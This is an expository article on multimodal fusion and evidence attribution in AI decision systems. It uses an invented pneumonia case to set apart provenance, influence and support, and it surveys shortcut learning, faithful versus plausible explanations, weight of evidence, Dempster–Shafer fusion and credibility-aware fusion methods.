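# Multimodal fusion and evidence attribution in AI decision systems

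## What it means for a source to ground a decision

Multimodal fusion combines several kinds of signal, such as images, text, sound and sensor readings, into a single output. Evidence attribution means finding out which of those signals the output relied on. Fusion makes attribution difficult. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) note in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that a radiologist draws on the image, the patient's history and the laboratory results, and that a colleague who doubts the diagnosis can ask which of these decided it. Fusing the same inputs typically makes an AI system more accurate, but its user receives only the final prediction. Mishra and colleagues add that networks with several inputs often rely on whichever is easiest to learn from, sometimes so heavily that they do worse than a network with one input. They also note that accuracy on the task does not show which input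 a prediction relied on.

### The pneumonia case

In an invented case, a clinic admits a 70-year-old woman with a cough and a fever. City Hospital has sent her chest X-ray, which shows a faint haze at the base of the right lung that a radiologist would hesitate over. The laboratory has measured her C-reactive protein, a substance in the blood that rises with inflammation, at 240 milligrams per litre. In a short note, the admitting doctor has recorded three days of fever, crackling sounds over the right lung, and suspected pneumonia.

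The clinic's software has two parts. An image model turns the X-ray into a score between 0 and 1, and a final component is meant to use that score, the laboratory value and the text of the note to calculate a probability of pneumonia. For this patient, the image model gives 0.93 and the final component gives 0.88, which is enough to raise a flag. The software displays a sentence beside the flag, "Opacity in the right lower lung, a raised inflammatory marker and clinical signs suggest pneumonia." The woman does have pneumonia, so the flag is correct.

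A modality is a kind of input, and the case has three: image, laboratory values and text. A source is a particular item that evidence can come from, such as this X-ray or note. How finely to divide sources is a choice. In *ContextCite* (2024), a method for tracing a language model's answer back to the text it received, a source can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or even a word. A subsystem is a part of the system that produces an output for other parts to use, such as the image model. Fusion happens in the final component, which receives the image model's score of 0.93 but not the X-ray itself. If the flag is wrong, the fault may therefore lie in the X-ray or in the model that scored it.

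Attribution assigns an output, or shares of it, to modalities, sources or subsystems. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call the term overloaded because two research communities use it differently. People who work on citations attribute an output to a source that supports it (corroborative attribution), while people who study training data attribute it to the examples that caused the model to produce it (contributive attribution). A source can support an output without having caused it, or cause an output it doesn't support. *ContextCite* applies the same distinction to the material a model receives along with a question.

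### Three questions about one flag

The provenance of the pneumonia flag is the recorded history of the inputs and steps behind it. Influence is how much the output would change if someone removed or altered a source or a subsystem. Support is whether a source, read on its own terms, gives good reason for the conclusion, regardless of what the system did with it. A good log is enough to establish provenance, but measuring influence requires an experiment on the system, and judging support requires someone who knows about pneumonia.

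In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) define a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. They observe that most earlier evaluations tested only for support.

The standard test for influence is ablation, which means removing or blanking part of the input or system to see how the output changes. If an engineer blanks the doctor's note and the probability stays at 0.88, the note had no influence that this test can detect.

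Published ablations usually report results for whole test sets. *M2G-LLM* (2026) describes a clinical prediction system that takes notes, laboratory results, diagnosis codes and images. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, is 64.55 with all four and 58.34 without the laboratory results. The system evidently uses laboratory results in general, but these scores cannot show whether they mattered for one particular woman with a cough.

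### How the answers come apart

Suppose that an engineer now investigates the clinic's correct flag, and finds the following.

| Source | Did it enter the system? | Did it change the output? | Does it justify the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical note | Yes | No | In part |
| Chest X-ray | Yes | Yes, by way of a hospital label | Hardly |
| C-reactive protein | No | No | In good part |

The log accurately lists the note's full text among the inputs. But the engineer can replace the note with an empty page or another patient's note without changing the probability.

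Real systems come close to this. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a collection of questions about CT and MRI scans, describes how a question that names the lung can lead a model to answer "pneumonia" whatever the image shows. Without any image, the model Lingshu often went from the organ in the question to a common disease of that organ, such as osteoarthritis for the knee, and sometimes this matched the answer it gave with the image. A correct answer about a scan is thus weak evidence that the scan did anything. (The same work puts many of the model's other failures down to the sheer difficulty of recognising fine-grained pathology, so it would be too strong to say that the images go to waste.)

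In a milder example, adding laboratory values to text and radiographs barely changed the scores of *MoMA* (2025), a system that grades the severity of injuries. Its average F1 on chest trauma rose from 0.834 to 0.836. On two related tasks, it fell by 0.004 in one and rose by 0.004 in the other. These changes are far smaller than the uncertainty around the scores. The laboratory values may still have changed some outputs, helping with some patients and hurting with others, or they may have repeated what the text already contained.

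The X-ray is a stranger case because it did drive the output. The image model's score barely drops when the engineer blanks out the lungs, but it falls from 0.93 to 0.40 and the flag disappears when she blanks out the upper corner, where City Hospital prints its name. City Hospital takes the sickest patients in the region, and most of its films in the training data came from people with pneumonia.

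Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of films counted as positive for pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random positive film ranks above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the pooled films, their network reached 0.931, while ranking films by hospital alone, without using the images, reached 0.861. Within each hospital, where knowing the origin doesn't help, the same network reached only 0.805 and 0.733. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the films from these two sites, partly by using a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

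These results don't quite prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital, since a network can detect a cue without relying on it. Zech and colleagues came closer with a further experiment, in which they assembled training sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new films from the same hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana University, which had supplied no training data. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, which made the hospital a predictor of pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 on films from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 on films from Indiana.

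Cropping out the corner would not have fixed the problem either, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The problem has persisted since 2018. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a classifier that told large public X-ray collections apart almost perfectly. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that a model separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays partly by "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

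If a third of one hospital's films are positive and about one in a hundred of another's, the hospital label is evidence, and a good statistician would use it. But the label reflects where sick people go, not anything specific to this woman's lungs, and it loses its value when the system moves to a new hospital. A doctor who already knows that the film came from City Hospital, and who takes 0.93 for a reading of the lungs, will also count the same fact twice. So the X-ray had a large influence but gave little of the kind of support the system's users thought they were getting.

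The mismatch would have been harder to spot if the X-ray had clearly shown pneumonia. The image as a whole would then have both changed the output and justified the diagnosis, even though the change came from the corner and only the lung supported the diagnosis. An attribution to the whole image would have looked perfect. Seeing the mismatch requires treating parts of the image as separate sources.

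The final component received a blank instead of the laboratory value because the laboratory had filed the value under a code that the clinic's software did not recognise. Yet the value is the best single reason on file for the diagnosis. According to *The Diagnostic Value of Serum C-Reactive Protein for Identifying Pneumonia*, a C-reactive protein level above 200 milligrams per litre makes pneumonia likely in hospital patients with acute respiratory symptoms, and a level below 75 makes it unlikely.

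Support of this sort depends on the patient and on what else the doctor knows. *Prediction model for pneumonia in primary care patients* covers 249 people who had not been admitted to hospital, 30 of whom had pneumonia on the X-ray. C-reactive protein predicted the disease better than the other blood markers, but adding it to a model that included the patients' symptoms did not improve the classification. Sources also often support a decision jointly. Zech and colleagues point out that a positive X-ray is necessary but not sufficient for a diagnosis of pneumonia, because the clinical signs also have to fit.

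A source can influence a decision even when it contradicts that decision. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a radiologist's report that describes a patient as "here to evaluate for pneumonia" and concludes that nothing suggests the disease. An automatic labelling program, which works from the wording of reports, still marked the X-ray as positive because the report mentioned pneumonia.

### Faithful and plausible accounts

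The sentence beside the clinic's flag mentions the lung, the inflammatory marker and the clinical signs. A doctor would find it plausible, but it is wrong about how the system used all three. The score came from the hospital label, the system never received the marker, and the note had no effect.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard vocabulary for this. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output. The clinic's sentence is plausible but unfaithful. "The words City Hospital in the upper corner raised the score" would be faithful, but it describes bad grounds for the decision. No doctor would accept it as a reason to prescribe antibiotics, which is why the doctor would want to know about it. Written explanations are especially prone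 to being plausible without being faithful. A citation can also be correct without being faithful, for instance when a model answers from memory and then attaches a passage that fits.

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation describes how the model reached it. They also argue that human approval cannot be used to test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

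Better decisions by users also don't prove that an explanation shows what the system relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

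Testing an explanation requires intervening on the model. If an explanation names certain parts of the input as decisive, erasing those parts should change the output, and erasing the rest should not. The clinic's sentence fails this test immediately. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still relies on the 2020 distinction and states the general requirement that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it.

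However, passing is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it won't match what the model does for some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They prefer to ask for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. For example, explaining the clinic's image model in terms of lung tissue might be nearly right for films without a hospital label and badly wrong for those from City Hospital.

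### Tokens, layers and attention heads

Unlike erasing inputs, other methods examine what happens inside the network. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. A vision-language model, which also takes images, typically cuts the image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers too. A patch of a lung image and the word "fever" then have the same form, so the network can mix them.

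The mixing happens in layers, of which a large model has dozens. Each layer revises all the lists and passes them on to the next. Within a layer, units called attention heads move information between tokens. For each token *i*, a head computes a weight *a<sub>ij</sub>* for every token *j* that it can draw on, with the weights adding up to 1. The head then adds the weighted sum Σ<sub>j</sub> *a<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>* to token *i*'s list, where *v<sub>j</sub>* is the content that token *j* passes on. The list for "pneumonia" can therefore come to include information from the "no" before it or from a patch of the X-ray. After many layers, most lists contain some information from across the input, which is one reason it is hard to trace a piece of information back to its source.

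Different cues can show up at different depths of a model. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied the image half of a medical vision-language model, an older design with layers but no attention heads. They trained 17 small classifiers to detect disease, each from the model's internal values at a different depth. For collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest drain, the classifiers' confidence stayed low until the thirteenth block of layers, where films with and without a drain began to separate. This fits earlier results on small, local cues. In a second collection of X-rays, from two makes of scanner, confidence jumped as early as the third block. But one scanner had supplied only four positive test cases, and its films carried a letter R in the corner, so Pedersen and colleagues do not conclude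 which kind of cue was responsible. The drain result is also less certain because, of five films labelled as having no drain that they checked by eye, three had one.

A classifier of this kind can show that information is present at some depth, but whether the output depends on that information is again a question of influence. Similarly, a large attention weight on a token may not mean that the model relied on it. Jacovi and Goldberg point to several studies that cast doubt on attention as a faithful explanation.

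## How signals are combined, and when their contributions stay readable

Attention layers are one way to combine signals, and they are among the hardest to trace afterwards. The stage at which signals are combined largely determines how easily their contributions can be traced. *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (Tenali, Sidheekh et al., 2026) uses the usual division into late, early and intermediate fusion.

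### Late, early and intermediate fusion

In late fusion, a separate model for each modality makes a prediction, and a final step combines the predictions by averaging, by voting or with a small trained model. The clinic's system would use late fusion if an image model, a laboratory model and a text model each gave a probability of pneumonia and the software averaged the three. An engineer could then look up each probability and calculate how much it added to the average. She still could not see why the image model gave 0.93, so late fusion alone would not have exposed the hospital label.

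Late fusion loses information that appears only when two inputs are examined together. The doctor heard crackling over the right lung, which makes a haze on the right side of the film stronger evidence than a haze on the left. But once the image model has reduced the film to the number 0.93, no later step can check which side the haze was on. For this reason, Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues (2023) deny in *MultiModN* that late fusion is truly multimodal. That is a little harsh, since the final step can still learn to give more weight to a high image score when the laboratory value is also high.

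Early fusion joins the inputs before any model interprets them, typically by putting all their numbers in one list. A single model can then learn to match the crackles to the haze, but the engineer can't look up a separate verdict for each modality because the model never produces one. Tenali and colleagues add that early fusion is very sensitive to noise. Readability can depend as much on the form of the calculation as on its timing. If an early-fusion model is a plain weighted sum, each number contributes its value times its weight, and the engineer can total these products by modality.

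Intermediate fusion gives each modality its own encoder, a network that turns the input into internal numbers called features, and then mixes the features in shared layers. Vision-language models use this approach, which Tenali and colleagues call dominant in deep learning. Attention mixes image and text information across positions in such a network, but certain positions are still labeled as an image patch or a word, so their contents can be mistaken for purely image or text evidence.

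The fusion design also affects how much information there is to attribute to each modality. In *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) examined six vision-language models on six benchmarks. They found that the fusion architecture greatly affected how much information was unique to one modality, how much both carried, and how much appeared only when the two were combined.

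Many real systems, including the clinic's, are hybrids of these designs.

### When contributions add up exactly

Exact shares exist if the sources are independent in the right way. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the patient has pneumonia, and let *E*<sub>1</sub>, *E*<sub>2</sub> and *E*<sub>3</sub> be the X-ray, the laboratory value and the note. Bayes' theorem, in the form that uses odds, gives

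P(*H* | *E*<sub>1</sub>, *E*<sub>2</sub>, *E*<sub>3</sub>) / P(not *H* | *E*<sub>1</sub>, *E*<sub>2</sub>, *E*<sub>3</sub>) = [P(*H*) / P(not *H*)] × [P(*E*<sub>1</sub>, *E*<sub>2</sub>, *E*<sub>3</sub> | *H*) / P(*E*<sub>1</sub>, *E*<sub>2</sub>, *E*<sub>3</sub> | not *H*)].

The left side is the posterior odds, and the first bracket on the right is the prior odds. Now suppose that the sources are conditionally independent. This means that among patients with pneumonia, knowing the X-ray and the note doesn't help anyone predict the laboratory value (and likewise for the other sources), and that the same holds among patients without pneumonia. The last bracket then splits into three likelihood ratios, one per source:

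posterior odds = prior odds × LR<sub>1</sub> × LR<sub>2</sub> × LR<sub>3</sub>, where LR<sub>i</sub> = P(*E*<sub>i</sub> | *H*) / P(*E*<sub>i</sub> | not *H*).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each source contributes log LR<sub>i</sub>, called its weight of evidence. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) traces the idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878 and credits the statistician I. J. Good with popularizing it. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good ranks the topic as almost as important as probability. A common unit is the deciban, and a source's weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of LR<sub>i</sub>.

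Suppose that one in ten patients like the woman at the clinic has pneumonia, so the prior odds are 1:9. Suppose also that, compared with patients without pneumonia, those with it are six times as likely to have a film like hers, three times as likely to have her laboratory value, and twice as likely to have a note like hers. These invented figures describe the strength of the evidence, which the clinic's faulty software did not calculate. The posterior odds are 1/9 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 4, or 4:1, a probability of 80%.

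| Source | Likelihood ratio | Weight (decibans) | Share of total weight | Probability without this source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 6 | 7.8 | 50% | 40% |
| C-reactive protein | 3 | 4.8 | 31% | 57% |
| Clinical note | 2 | 3.0 | 19% | 67% |

The weights total 15.6 decibans. Adding them to the prior odds of −9.5 decibans gives 6.0 (calculated from unrounded values), which corresponds to odds of 4:1. Percentages do not add in this way, because the gain from each piece of evidence depends on the order. The X-ray raises the probability by 30 points if it comes first, from 10% to 40%, and by 40 points if it comes last, from 40% to 80%. It adds 7.8 decibans in either position.

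In a system that actually makes this calculation, removing a source lowers the log-odds by exactly that source's weight, so the weight measures the source's influence. It also measures support, but only if the ratios are right. If the ratio of 6 came from data in which sick patients' films carried City Hospital's name, the X-ray would still get a weight of 7.8 decibans.

The weight of evidence for a hypothesis also depends on the alternative it is compared with. Haze that strongly favors pneumonia over healthy lungs may not favor pneumonia over heart failure, which can also cloud the lungs. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* treats this as an advantage and proposes explaining a model's output by how much evidence each feature, or group of features, gives for it over an alternative. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*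 (2026) uses weight of evidence to evaluate explanations that score a model's input features.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose now that the doctor wrote "suspected pneumonia" only because she had seen the radiologist's report on the X-ray. Her note is then a vaguer copy of the report. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) gives the general rule, which does not require independence:

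weight(*E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>) = weight(*E*<sub>1</sub>) + weight(*E*<sub>2</sub>, given *E*<sub>1</sub>).

Once the X-ray report is known, a doctor who merely passes it on is equally likely to write her note whether or not the patient has pneumonia. The note's likelihood ratio, given the X-ray, is therefore 1, and its weight is zero. Removing the note's factor of 2 leaves odds of 1/9 × 6 × 3 = 2, or 2:1, which is a probability of 67%. The earlier figure of 80% was too high because it counted the X-ray twice.

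Even the correct total does not determine how much each source contributed. If the note comes first, it keeps its ratio of 2, and the X-ray adds only a factor of 3, because their combined ratio is 6. The X-ray's weight is therefore 7.8 decibans if it comes first and 4.8 if it comes second, and the probabilities give no reason to prefer either order.

Engineers face the same problem in sensor networks. Suppose two radar stations, Alpha and Bravo, track an aircraft. Alpha sends its estimate to Bravo, and Bravo combines it with its own estimate and sends the result back. If Alpha's software treats this result as new evidence, it counts Alpha's measurement twice. After several rounds, both stations report near certainty from only two measurements. Engineers could detect the repetition from a record of where each estimate came from, but large, changing networks often don't keep one.

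Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann (1997), in *A Non-divergent Estimation Algorithm in the Presence of Unknown Correlations*, proposed a way to combine estimates without knowing how far they overlap, which they named covariance intersection. Each station reports an estimate (*a* or *b*) and a covariance matrix (*A* or *B*), which describes how large its errors tend to be in each direction. If the errors are independent, the standard method adds the inverse matrices, *C*<sup>−1</sup> = *A*<sup>−1</sup> + *B*<sup>−1</sup>. Covariance intersection averages them instead:

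*C*<sup>−1</sup> = *ωA*<sup>−1</sup> + (1 − *ω*)*B*<sup>−1</sup>, and *C*<sup>−1</sup>*c* = *ωA*<sup>−1</sup>*a* + (1 − *ω*)*B*<sup>−1</sup>*b*.

Here *c* is the combined estimate, *C* is its covariance, and *ω* is a number between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make *C* as small as possible. If neither station understates its own errors, *C* doesn't understate the error in *c*, whatever the overlap.

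Suppose that each station reports a variance of 4 for a single quantity. The standard method gives a combined variance of 2. If Bravo has only copied Alpha, the true variance is still 4, and covariance intersection gives 4. If the stations are independent, covariance intersection wastes half the information. It does better when the stations are precise in different directions. Suppose that Alpha has a variance of 1 from north to south and 9 from east to west, and Bravo has the reverse. With *ω* = 0.5, covariance intersection gives a combined variance of 1.8 in both directions, while the standard method gives 0.9.

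The number *ω* guards against unknown overlap between the stations' evidence and doesn't measure Alpha's share of it. For example, when both stations report a variance of 4, *ω* = 0.1 and *ω* = 0.9 give the same combined variance.

### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's example

Sources can also contradict each other. The theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s addresses this and can also represent a lack of evidence. Each source distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of possible answers, so it can place some mass on "pneumonia" and the rest on the full set "pneumonia or not". If a laboratory value is missing, all its mass goes on the full set, and it doesn't affect the combined result. A probability of 50% would not distinguish this missing evidence from strong evidence on both sides.

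To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from one by every mass from the other and gives each product to the answers that both sets have in common. Some pairs of sets have no answer in common, and their products make up the conflict mass *K*. The rule throws *K* away and scales up the rest:

*m*(*A*) = [1 / (1 − *K*)] × Σ *m*<sub>1</sub>(*B*) *m*<sub>2</sub>(*C*), over all pairs *B*, *C* whose intersection is *A*.

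The rule can also double-count evidence, because it assumes that the sources are distinct. If a source puts 0.9 on pneumonia and 0.1 on the full set, combining it with a copy of itself raises the value for pneumonia to 0.99.

In 1979, the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published an example that critics of Dempster's rule still use. Two doctors examine a patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the conflict mass is 0.9999. Scaling up the remainder gives the tumour a mass of exactly 1, which means the diagnosis is certain, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

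Removing either Adams's or Baker's opinion would reduce confidence in the tumour diagnosis from 100% to 1%. Each opinion therefore strongly influences a conclusion that neither supports.

Defenders reply that the example has bad inputs. Adams assigned zero to concussion, which taken literally rules it out, and Baker did the same to meningitis. That leaves only a tumour, and multiplying probabilities in the ordinary Bayesian way gives the same answer. If each doctor had instead assigned 0.98 to their own favoured diagnosis and 0.01 to the other's, the tumour would end up at about 0.5%, with meningitis and concussion at just under 50% each.

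This reply seems right about doctors, who rarely mean zero when they leave out a diagnosis. It is less reassuring about software, because a classifier can easily give the correct diagnosis a probability of one in a million. If Adams and Baker each gave the other's preferred diagnosis that probability, the combined probability of a tumour would still be 98%.

Shafer's remedy is to discount each source before combining them. Allowing a 10% chance that each doctor is unreliable moves a tenth of each doctor's mass to the full set. Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion 47% each, the tumour 1%, and 5% to the full set.

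Other replies change what happens to the conflict. Ronald Yager moves it to the full set, so almost all of the combined mass represents ignorance. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade would assign 0.9801 to "meningitis or concussion", which is probably what a colleague would conclude from the disagreement. Philippe Smets leaves the conflict mass visible, as a sign that a source may be wrong or that the right diagnosis may be missing from the list. Whichever method a designer prefers, the conflict mass of 0.9999 is the most useful number in the calculation, and a system that displays only the final diagnosis hides it.

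### Learning how far to trust each source

Evidential networks learn the masses from data. *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Han et al., 2021) trains one network per modality to output evidence *e*<sub>k</sub> for each of *n* classes. The belief in class *k* is *e*<sub>k</sub> / (*n* + Σ*e*), and the remainder, *n* / (*n* + Σ*e*), is the uncertainty. With two classes, 8 units of evidence for pneumonia and none against give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. A simplified version of Dempster's rule then combines the modalities. An engineer can inspect each modality's belief and uncertainty before they are combined, but both are outputs of a trained network, and a network that has learned to rely on the hospital label would still output high evidence.

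*Credibility-Aware Multi-Modal Fusion Using Probabilistic Circuits* (Sidheekh, Tenali and colleagues, 2024) combines the predictions of separate models with a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that represents a joint probability distribution. The circuit makes it possible to calculate exactly, with little computation, what the final prediction would be without one of the models' predictions. The paper defines a source's credibility as how much the final predicted distribution differs with and without that source, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

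Credibility in this sense is a measure of influence. In the pneumonia calculation with independent sources, scaling the three divergences to total 100% gives the X-ray 68%, the laboratory value 24% and the note 9%, allowing for rounding. The weights of evidence gave 50%, 31% and 19%. Both calculations are exact and use the same probabilities for the same patient. Readers therefore learn little from a figure such as "68% X-ray" unless they know which measure produced it.

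A reliable source can also score low. An accurate note that repeats what the X-ray shows scores zero, while a broken sensor that reverses the decision can score highly. Adams and Baker would each receive a very high score for a tumour they both doubted.

Tenali and colleagues let credibility vary with the situation, because a camera that works well in daylight may be useless in a dark tunnel. An extra network takes in features from all modalities, summarises them as a context, and uses it to set the circuit's weights for each case.

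In their main test, Tenali and colleagues pair pictures of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken digits. In the training data, they replaced 70% of the pictures of 1, 5 and 8, and 70% of the recordings of 0, 6 and 7, with items from other classes. They then varied this percentage in the test data. With an average weighted by fixed credibility, accuracy fell from 98.9% with no replacements to 70.5% when they replaced every picture or recording in those classes. With context-dependent credibility, it fell only from 97.7% to 97.0%.

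However, a variant that takes its answer directly from the circuit became more accurate as the corruption increased, from 99.2% to 99.6%. On photographs of rooms paired with depth images, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 64.2%. For the digits, the corruption itself probably helps identify the answer. Wrong pictures occur only with 1, 5 and 8, so a network that detects one can narrow ten digits down to three. For the rooms, Tenali and colleagues suggest instead that the noise stops one modality from dominating. They acknowledge that their corruptions depend on the class and that real sensor faults may be more random.

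There is also some doubt about which method produced these numbers. In one version of the paper, the context network receives a description of the corruption as an extra input, and the paper states that a system could estimate that description from the data. The first version, which Tenali and colleagues posted in March 2026, reports the same results for a method without that input.

Tenali and colleagues also checked how often the intact modality received at least as much credibility as the corrupted one. For digits with corrupted sound, this happened in about 17% of cases when credibility was fixed and in nearly all cases when it depended on context. For rooms with a corrupted photograph, it happened in only 53% to 55% of cases with the context-dependent method, barely better than chance.

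The context also complicates attribution. Tenali and colleagues describe their score as an exact calculation of each modality's influence. To score the sound, the circuit removes the sound model's prediction but keeps the context, which the extra network calculated partly from the sound. The recording can therefore still affect how much weight the picture receives, so the score gives the exact influence of the sound model's prediction but leaves out some of the sound's influence.

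Weighting sources by context showed no clear benefit when the sources were language models. Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts*, prompted a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to answer multiple-choice questions as an expert in medicine, physics or computer science. Averaging the three experts with context-dependent weights gave 66.54% correct answers, the same as with fixed learned weights, and both figures had an uncertainty of about four points. The experts are one model with different instructions, so they probably share many mistakes, and no choice of weights can correct a mistake that all three make.

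Even an accurate weight can misrepresent how much a modality contributes. In *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) account for networks' tendency to depend on the easiest modality. They model each modality's effective contribution as its displayed weight times this built-in dependence, which they estimate by dropping each modality and measuring the change in output. If the dependence is 1.4 for sound and 0.6 for images, equal weights of 0.5 would give sound 70% of the effective total. They also report that one popular noise estimator missed mild noise and still gave considerable weight to a heavily corrupted image.

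### Architectures built to keep contributions apart

*MultiModN* processes the modalities one after another. It starts with a list of numbers called the state. Each modality has its own encoder, which updates the state using that modality's data and passes it to the next encoder. A decoder can turn the state into a prediction at any point, so a doctor could see how the probability changes after each of the X-ray, the laboratory value and the note.

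Swamy and colleagues derive two measures from this design. The importance score is how far the prediction moves when a single encoder runs on the initial state. The cumulative prediction is recorded after each encoder as all of them run in order. If the clinical note only repeats the X-ray, an ideal version of the system would give the note a positive importance score but show no change in the cumulative prediction when the note arrives after the X-ray. Both results would be correct, because the importance score measures the note's effect on its own, while the change in the cumulative prediction shows what the note adds to the X-ray. The implementation fixes the order of the encoders, and that order determines which one is credited with shared evidence. Swamy and colleagues say that training with random orders could remove this dependence.

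Across ten tasks in medicine, education and weather, MultiModN, which keeps the steps apart, was as accurate as a system that joins the features of all modalities at once. The medical tests covered 921 patients and used chest X-rays, measurements over time, demographic data and notes on echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart. The text had the highest importance scores, but it describes images, so separating the inputs by modality doesn't guarantee that they are separated by origin.

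Missing data also matters for attribution, because a modality's absence can influence a system's output. Swamy and colleagues removed one modality from up to 80% of the training patients in one diagnostic class, then reversed the pattern in the test data. The system that joins all features at once fills gaps with neutral values, and it had learned to associate those gaps with the diagnosis. Its AUC fell to 0.385, which is worse than guessing. MultiModN skips the encoder of a missing modality, and its performance fell by only about 10%.

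Another approach turns the image into a few measurements before fusion. *Quantifying contributions within multimodal fusion for clinical decisions* (2026) combines measurements from images with clinical data to screen for developmental dysplasia of the hip, a condition in which the joint forms abnormally. The method reports a contribution for each measurement and each clinical item, and classifies patients at least as well as established fusion methods. A measurement's contribution is easier to check than one from thousands of unnamed features, because a doctor can measure the image again. But the method calculates contributions from the measurements, not the image itself, so a measurement error would count as part of the image's contribution.

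*DAFTED* (Stym-Popper, Painchaud and colleagues, 2026) starts from the most informative modality and adds the others, while separating shared information from information specific to each modality. In 239 patients, the method graded the severity of high blood pressure with an AUC above 90%. The AUC measures classification performance, not whether the part labelled "specific" really contains information from only one modality.

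The same question arises more sharply for Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CERD*, who decompose each prediction into contributions from modalities, including modalities that the patient's record lacks. One of their two datasets covers Alzheimer's disease, with brain scans (MRI), genetics, clinical assessments and laboratory samples. The system works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns each available modality into tokens, and a generator reconstructs the tokens of each missing modality from the available ones.
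2. The system marks every token as observed or generated. An attention layer and a set of specialised sub-networks then mix and process the tokens.
3. Eleven branches make separate predictions from the results. One branch takes the features of all four modalities, four take one modality each, and six take a pair.
4. The system weights the branches by how confident they are and whether their inputs were observed, and adds them up. It divides each branch's contribution equally among the modalities in the branch's name.

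The contributions add up exactly to the predicted probability, but they would do so even if the system credited them to the wrong modality. This can happen because the MRI branch receives its features after the attention layer has mixed the modalities. Suppose the MRI tokens hold (*s*, 0) before mixing, where *s* comes from the scan, and the clinical tokens hold (0, *t*), where *t* comes from the assessment. An attention head that gives the MRI position a weight of 0.6 and the clinical position 0.4 writes (0.6*s*, 0.4*t*) at the MRI position. If the MRI branch uses only the second number, its prediction depends entirely on the clinical assessment, but the system credits the result to MRI. The design doesn't prevent this, though nothing shows that the trained system does it to such an extreme degree.

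The problem is clear when a modality is missing. When Wan and colleagues hid the genetic data of patients who had it, and the system generated a replacement, the contribution of genetics fell from 27.5% to 16.8%. The drop is partly built in, because an observed modality has a reliability of 1 and a generated one always has less, though they take it as confirmation that the system relies less on generated evidence. The remaining 16.8% cannot reflect anything the system learned from the patient's genes, since the replacement was generated from the other three modalities alone. The label "generated" is accurate, but calling the contribution "genetics" could lead a doctor to believe that the system had the patient's genetic data.

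Wan and colleagues also compared the modality contributions in their model with Shapley values from two other classifiers trained on the same data. A Shapley value averages a contributor's effect over all orders of adding the contributors. All three methods ranked MRI first for Alzheimer's disease, and behaviour and environment first in a second dataset on attention disorders. This agreement suggests that these modalities are useful for the two tasks, but it cannot show what the MRI branch uses, because the other classifiers have no such branch.

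A direct test is to keep a patient's scan, replace her clinical assessment with another patient's, and check whether the MRI branch's prediction changes. In MultiModN, the importance score for a single encoder necessarily passes this test because no other modality enters the calculation. CERD could also pass if it ran the mixing layers separately for each branch, using only the modalities in that branch's name, and dropped the branches for missing modalities. This would take up to eleven runs instead of one, and the MRI branch could no longer use the clinical assessment to interpret the scan.

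## Why a written explanation does not show the evidence used

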